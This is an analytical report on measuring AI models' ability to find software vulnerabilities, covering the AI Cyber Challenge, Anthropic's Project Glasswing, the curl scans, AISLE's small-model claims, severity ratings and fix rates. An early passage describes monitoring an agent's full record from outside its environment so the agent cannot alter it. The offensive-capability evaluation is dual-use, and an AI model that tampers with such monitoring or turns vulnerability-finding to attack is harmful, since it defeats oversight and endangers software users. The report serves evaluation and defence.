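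Epoch AI's method could put the stable and changing sets on one scale if enough models take both and aren't already at the ceiling of the old set. Evaluators can't use GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, for example, to estimate how much harder OpenAI's newer V8 test is, because any sufficiently high level of ability would produce a perfect score. They therefore need to introduce new tasks before the old ones saturate.

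The remaining proposal is to review the full record of what the agent did, including its reasoning, the files it opened and the outside information it used. Ideally, the monitoring software runs outside the agent's environment, where the agent can't alter it. Reading every record takes a lot of work, and Seah and colleagues warn that automatic reviewers miss problems and report false ones.

Such a review can correct scores that are too low as well as too high. In the governments' exercise, it revealed the wrong file name. On ExploitGym, it turned a near tie between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 into a clear lead for Mythos Preview.

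## Security research on software in use: what it adds to benchmarks

Benchmarks such as CyberGym test agents on known flaws, whereas a researcher who examines software in use can't be sure there is a flaw to find. The software's maintainers then decide whether a reported flaw is real and serious, and every mistaken report takes up their time. This research also has no maximum score, because nobody knows how many flaws a program contains.

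### Planted and real flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

The August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge included both planted and real software flaws. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this two-year competition for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. For about 143 hours, systems from seven teams examined 53 projects based on real open-source software. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

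The organisers planted 63 flaws. They wrote most of these themselves, using old flaws as models, so that no system could recall the answers from training. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that eight of the 48 scored projects contained no planted flaw, so a system could only find real ones there. (Cen Zhang led this study, while Andy Zhang led Cybench and BountyBench.)

Teams could earn points in four ways:

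- 1 to 2 points for a proof of concept
- 3 to 6 points for a repair that kept the software working
- 0.5 to 1 point for correctly judging whether an automated security alert was right
- up to 7 points for linking the submissions that concerned the same flaw, with a loss of up to 7 for linking them wrongly

The first three were worth half as much at the deadline as at the start. The organisers also reduced a team's score if many of its submissions were wrong. The reduction was negligible at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50% and 13% at 40%. These figures fit the formula

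penalty = (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of submissions that were correct.

This penalty is mild, since a maintainer would probably stop reading someone's reports after finding half of them wrong. It still moved Theori from second place to third, behind Trail of Bits. Theori lost 16.3 points and won $1.5 million instead of $3 million.

### What the teams found and what it cost

Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semi-final a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but it is a share of all 63 planted flaws; 43 is 80% of the 54 found.

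The systems also found 18 real flaws and produced 11 repairs for real flaws. We can't calculate a detection rate for real flaws because nobody knows how many the 54 million lines of code contained.

DARPA put the average cost in AIxCC at about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts every successful proof of concept, repair, judgement or set of links as a separate task. The teams spent $359,000 and found 72 distinct flaws, which is about $5,000 per flaw, including the repairs. That figure is a better comparison with a bounty, though it may overstate the cost of using one good system, because several teams often found the same flaw.

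The scores also measured how reliably each system ran. Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary fuzzing on the planted flaws and found that it could trigger 34 of them. They concluded that a system applying such basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three. Team Atlanta won largely because its system kept running, while the second- and third-place systems stopped working partway through the final.

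The teams found 22 planted flaws that fuzzing had missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to language models. In 15 of the 22 cases, however, the system knew which code had recently changed, which greatly narrowed the search.

After the final, DARPA paid the teams to use their systems on important open-source software. The teams had found 83 flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

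### Project Glasswing's first results

In Project Glasswing, partners use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software, so none of the flaws are planted. The project began with about 50 organisations in April 2026. In June Anthropic extended it to about 150 more (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity after a month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

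Mozilla's tests of Mythos Preview on Firefox 150 turned up 271 vulnerabilities, which it then fixed. Its earlier search of Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6 had found less than a tenth as many. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Partners received free use of the model, so they are not neutral judges.

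Public records also show a sharp rise in high and critical vulnerabilities. Epoch AI found that in April, 21 organisations recorded 142% more of them than the 2025 baseline, and in May, 262% more. Records often appear some time after a discovery, so Epoch AI expected the numbers to keep growing.

### Why the counts do not isolate ability

Spending on the search rose at the same time as the model improved. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing, and OpenAI started a similar programme, Daybreak. We can write the number of confirmed findings as

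F = S × y

where S is the amount spent and y is the number of findings per dollar. In May, F was about 3.6 times the baseline. If spending had tripled, y would have risen by only about 20%. If spending had grown tenfold, y would have fallen by nearly two thirds.

Even such a fall would not show that the new model was worse than its predecessors, because the first searches of a program usually find the easiest flaws, leaving flaws that cost more to find. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models already were as well, and that its advantage on a fixed budget was unclear.

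The Firefox result is somewhat better evidence because both models worked on the same product. Opus 4.6 also searched first, which left fewer easy flaws for Mythos Preview. But Anthropic does not report how much effort went into each search, so a more extensive search by Mythos Preview could explain part of the tenfold increase.

A fair comparison would give both models the same version of the code, from before anyone fixed the flaws either model had found. Both would have the same scaffold, instructions and budget, and reviewers would judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them. The evaluators would repeat each search several times and count each distinct flaw once.

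Rerunning the older model, Opus 4.6, with a larger budget would also help. If it found most of the same Firefox flaws at three times the price, the new model's main contribution would be a cheaper search, but if it still missed them at fifty times the price, the difference would look much more like one of ability.

### One confirmed flaw in curl

curl is a tool and code library for transferring data over networks, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it, which led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. It was therefore an unusually hard target for Mythos Preview. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, never received direct access to the model, but somebody who had access scanned the code and sent him a report in May 2026.

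The scan's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, confirms only one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. Epoch AI counts all four as false positives. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with few mistakes.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it was significantly more advanced than earlier tools at finding flaws. He does consider AI tools in general much better than traditional code analysers, and he cautioned that he could only judge the results on one project.

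Epoch AI took the result to mean that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview would have found. However, *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that curl's maintainers fixed 18 vulnerabilities in a single June release, including one that was 25 years old. AISLE, an AI security company, had found six of them. The Mythos Preview scan had therefore missed flaws that others could find. It was only one scan, so the model might have found more with repeated runs or different instructions.

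Two searches of the same code can give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. If one search finds a flaws, the other finds b, and m of these are the same, the total is about

N = ab / m

Evaluators can estimate the total number of flaws in a program from the overlap between two separate searches, as biologists do with animal populations. Suppose two searches find 20 and 30 flaws, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 60, and the searches have found 40 different flaws between them, so about 20 remain. The true total is probably higher, because flaws that are easy for one searcher tend to be easy for the other. Still, evaluators can compare a count of findings with this estimate.

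Flaws kept turning up in curl. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced another large release for October. One of its 22 vulnerabilities was the first of high severity since 2023, but Stenberg did not say in the announcement who had found it.

### A second Anthropic scan of curl

In November curl joined OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects for free. Anthropic does not appear to disclose which model it uses. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the first scan produced 45 reported vulnerabilities and that curl's maintainers reviewed all of them.

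| Maintainers' verdict | Mythos Preview, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| No bug | 3 | 4 |
| Total reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

All five confirmed vulnerabilities were low severity. One of the four reports in the "no bug" row recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability the report described.

The scan was much better at finding bugs than at identifying which of them affect security. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so they might have confirmed a few more under their old standard.

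Each report takes time to check, whether or not it describes a real vulnerability. If a maintainer spent one hour on each of the 45, the project would have spent nine hours for every confirmed vulnerability. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports are far too long and notes that many describe combinations of settings that no real user is likely to try.

By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. Many reports before spring 2026 described invented flaws. Most no longer do, and the problem now is the number of accurate reports about minor issues. The maintainers took a month off from vulnerability reports in July, and since late October they have asked people to report minor flaws in public so that more people can help.

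### AISLE's small models

AISLE questioned whether finding flaws requires a model like Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, who founded AISLE, describes giving small, cheap open models the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. The small models "recovered much of the same analysis". Fort concluded that a company's lasting advantage comes from the system around a model rather than the model itself.

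Critics replied that the small models had not needed to search for the flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that AISLE told the models which code to look at, described the flaw and gave further hints. Recognising a flaw in a few lines of code is much easier than finding it in a million lines.

A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* pointed to false alarms as a second problem. The small models recognised the flaw in all 18 cases where it was present, but also raised false alarms in 12 of the 18 cases where it was absent. At that rate, a program with 10,000 sound functions would produce about 6,700 false alarms, so the models would be useless as scanners without a good way to filter their results.

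Fort replied in the discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* that critics were confusing these "toy experiments" with AISLE's actual system. AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, tested whether six models could detect known flaws without flagging repaired code. Fort later claimed in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the company's system matches Mythos at finding unknown flaws and sometimes beats it.

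Maintainers' decisions support part of this claim. AISLE's six vulnerabilities in the June curl release are good evidence that its system can find flaws in heavily tested software. The security company VulnCheck describes a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that AISLE had found and helped fix well before Anthropic reported it. But these successes came from AISLE's whole system, so they don't show that a small model could find the flaws on its own. To compare AISLE's system with Mythos Preview, we would also need to know what each system's search cost and how many of its reports maintainers rejected.

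### What counts as a valid finding

The false-alarm rate depends on who judges the findings and what they count as valid. Anthropic has used its models to scan open-source projects since before Glasswing began and has engaged six outside security firms to check the results. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be valid.

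Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "valid" includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix. The 94.2% validity rate is therefore more comparable to the 91% of OSS Scanner's curl reports that identified real problems than to the 11% that curl's maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities. curl may be an extreme case, because it is so well tested and the firms prioritize more serious findings. But a high validity rate is still weak evidence that maintainers will consider the findings important.

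In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) questions the validity rate of the findings in Anthropic's public ledger, where he counted 202 fixed flaws and 247 entries marked as withdrawn or duplicate. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

However, a withdrawn entry isn't necessarily a false alarm, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when somebody already knew about the flaw or when an edit to the details creates a new entry. Duplicates do affect the count of distinct flaws. In November Anthropic lowered some of its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings.

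### Disagreement about severity

Counts of "high or critical" flaws depend on severity ratings, which often come from the model that found the flaws. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in open-source projects. They confirmed 1,587 were real but agreed with the rating for only 1,094, or 62.4% of those assessed. Anthropic applied that share to all 6,202 flaws with such a rating and estimated that nearly 3,900 would prove to be high or critical. This estimate assumes the reviewed flaws were typical of the rest.

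Maintainers agreed even less often. In Garrity's analysis of findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude considered 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers know how people use their software and whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, so their ratings are probably better. But they may have a reason to play down flaws in their own work.

Epoch AI suggested in June that better judgement of severity was one of Mythos Preview's main advantages over earlier models. The later figures don't compare models, so they can't refute this, but they show that Claude's severity ratings are too high to use without a check.

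An evaluator could report both sides' ratings for each flaw, because equal percentages can hide disagreement. Two people may each call half of the flaws serious but disagree about which half.

### Few reported flaws are fixed quickly

The number of fixes is a stricter measure than the number of valid reports, because a flaw is fixed only if a maintainer considers it worth repairing. Anthropic calls it more reliable, though slow. The May figures below come from a message posted by Openwall (2026), which quotes the dashboard, and from Anthropic's announcement the same day.

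| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security writer Schneier (2026) found it suspicious that almost none of the flaws had a fix. He also rejected the idea that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details.

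The number of fixes was low in May partly because many maintainers had only just received the reports, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Some fixes also go uncounted because the maintainers don't announce them. But the backlog has grown since. Between May and November, the number of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and fixes by about three. More than 3,000 of the reports in the November total went to maintainers without an outside check, so some may never need a fix.

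Anthropic partly answers the complaint about secrecy by publishing a hash of the details of each finding, then releasing the details after the maintainers have had time to respond. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't changed the details. This helps to establish what Anthropic had found and when, but not whether the flaw matters. Garrity also found a discrepancy in the records, with 202 fixed flaws in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard.

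The average time to a fix can also mislead. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, when maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 it had reported. If the average covers only those 75, it leaves out every flaw that was still waiting. For example, if maintainers fix two of ten flaws in two weeks and have not touched the other eight after three months, the average for the fixed flaws is still two weeks.

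It would be better to take all the flaws reported in one month and count how many the maintainers had fixed after 90 days. The result would still depend on how much time the maintainers had to work on fixes, so it is a better measure of the benefit to users than of the model's ability.

### What each finding costs

Cost per finding comes closest to a fair comparison because it accounts for spending. For Glasswing, we can calculate only a crude upper limit of $10,000 per serious flaw, which assumes that partners had used all $100 million of credits by late May to find 10,000 of them. The real figure was probably much lower, since the programme was less than two months old. This figure covers only the model, not the people who checked and repaired the flaws.

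The AI Cyber Challenge figure of about $5,000 per flaw is not directly comparable. It includes the cost of automatic repairs, but it covers flaws of every severity, and three quarters of them were planted. To be useful, a price would need to be reported with the severity of the flaws, who confirmed them and whether it includes the cost of unsuccessful searches.

### Research on cryptography

Cryptographers look for weaknesses in the mathematics that protects data. These weaknesses can exist even when programmers make no mistakes. For example, a model and one researcher could break a digital signature scheme that experts had reviewed for years, and its designers could then withdraw it.

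If the people with most reason to defend the scheme accepted the result, that would be strong evidence that the result was new and important. Few software flaws come with such a clear sign of difficulty.

A single success, however, would not be enough to estimate a success rate. We would also need to know how many other schemes the model had attacked without success and how much those attempts cost. It would also be hard to separate the researcher's contribution from the model's. An evaluator could give several researchers the same schemes and let only some of them use the model, but few researchers have the necessary skills, and the first break of an important scheme cannot be repeated.

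### Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test

Anthropic has tried to make the search for flaws repeatable with an internal test that uses projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. The model has to find a flaw and then try to exploit it. A crash counts as the lowest level of success, so the model gets some credit for finding a flaw even if it doesn't exploit it.

Epoch AI calls this perhaps the closest thing to an unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws. Claude Mythos 5 caused a crash 80% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 61.5%. The test is the same for every model, so a higher score can't simply come from searching more software, as it could in Glasswing.

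If the test had 100 independent targets, each score would have a standard error of about four points, so the 3.3-point gap between the two Mythos models could easily be chance. Opus 4.8 is about 15 points behind Mythos Preview, which is harder to attribute to chance. But it still caused crashes about four fifths as often, which fits Epoch AI's view that other models were already good at finding flaws.

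Outsiders can't check the targets because the test is private. Like CyberGym, it misses important flaws that don't cause crashes. Anthropic's published findings include ways to bypass a login and to forge a security certificate, and a model could become much better at finding such flaws without causing crashes more often.
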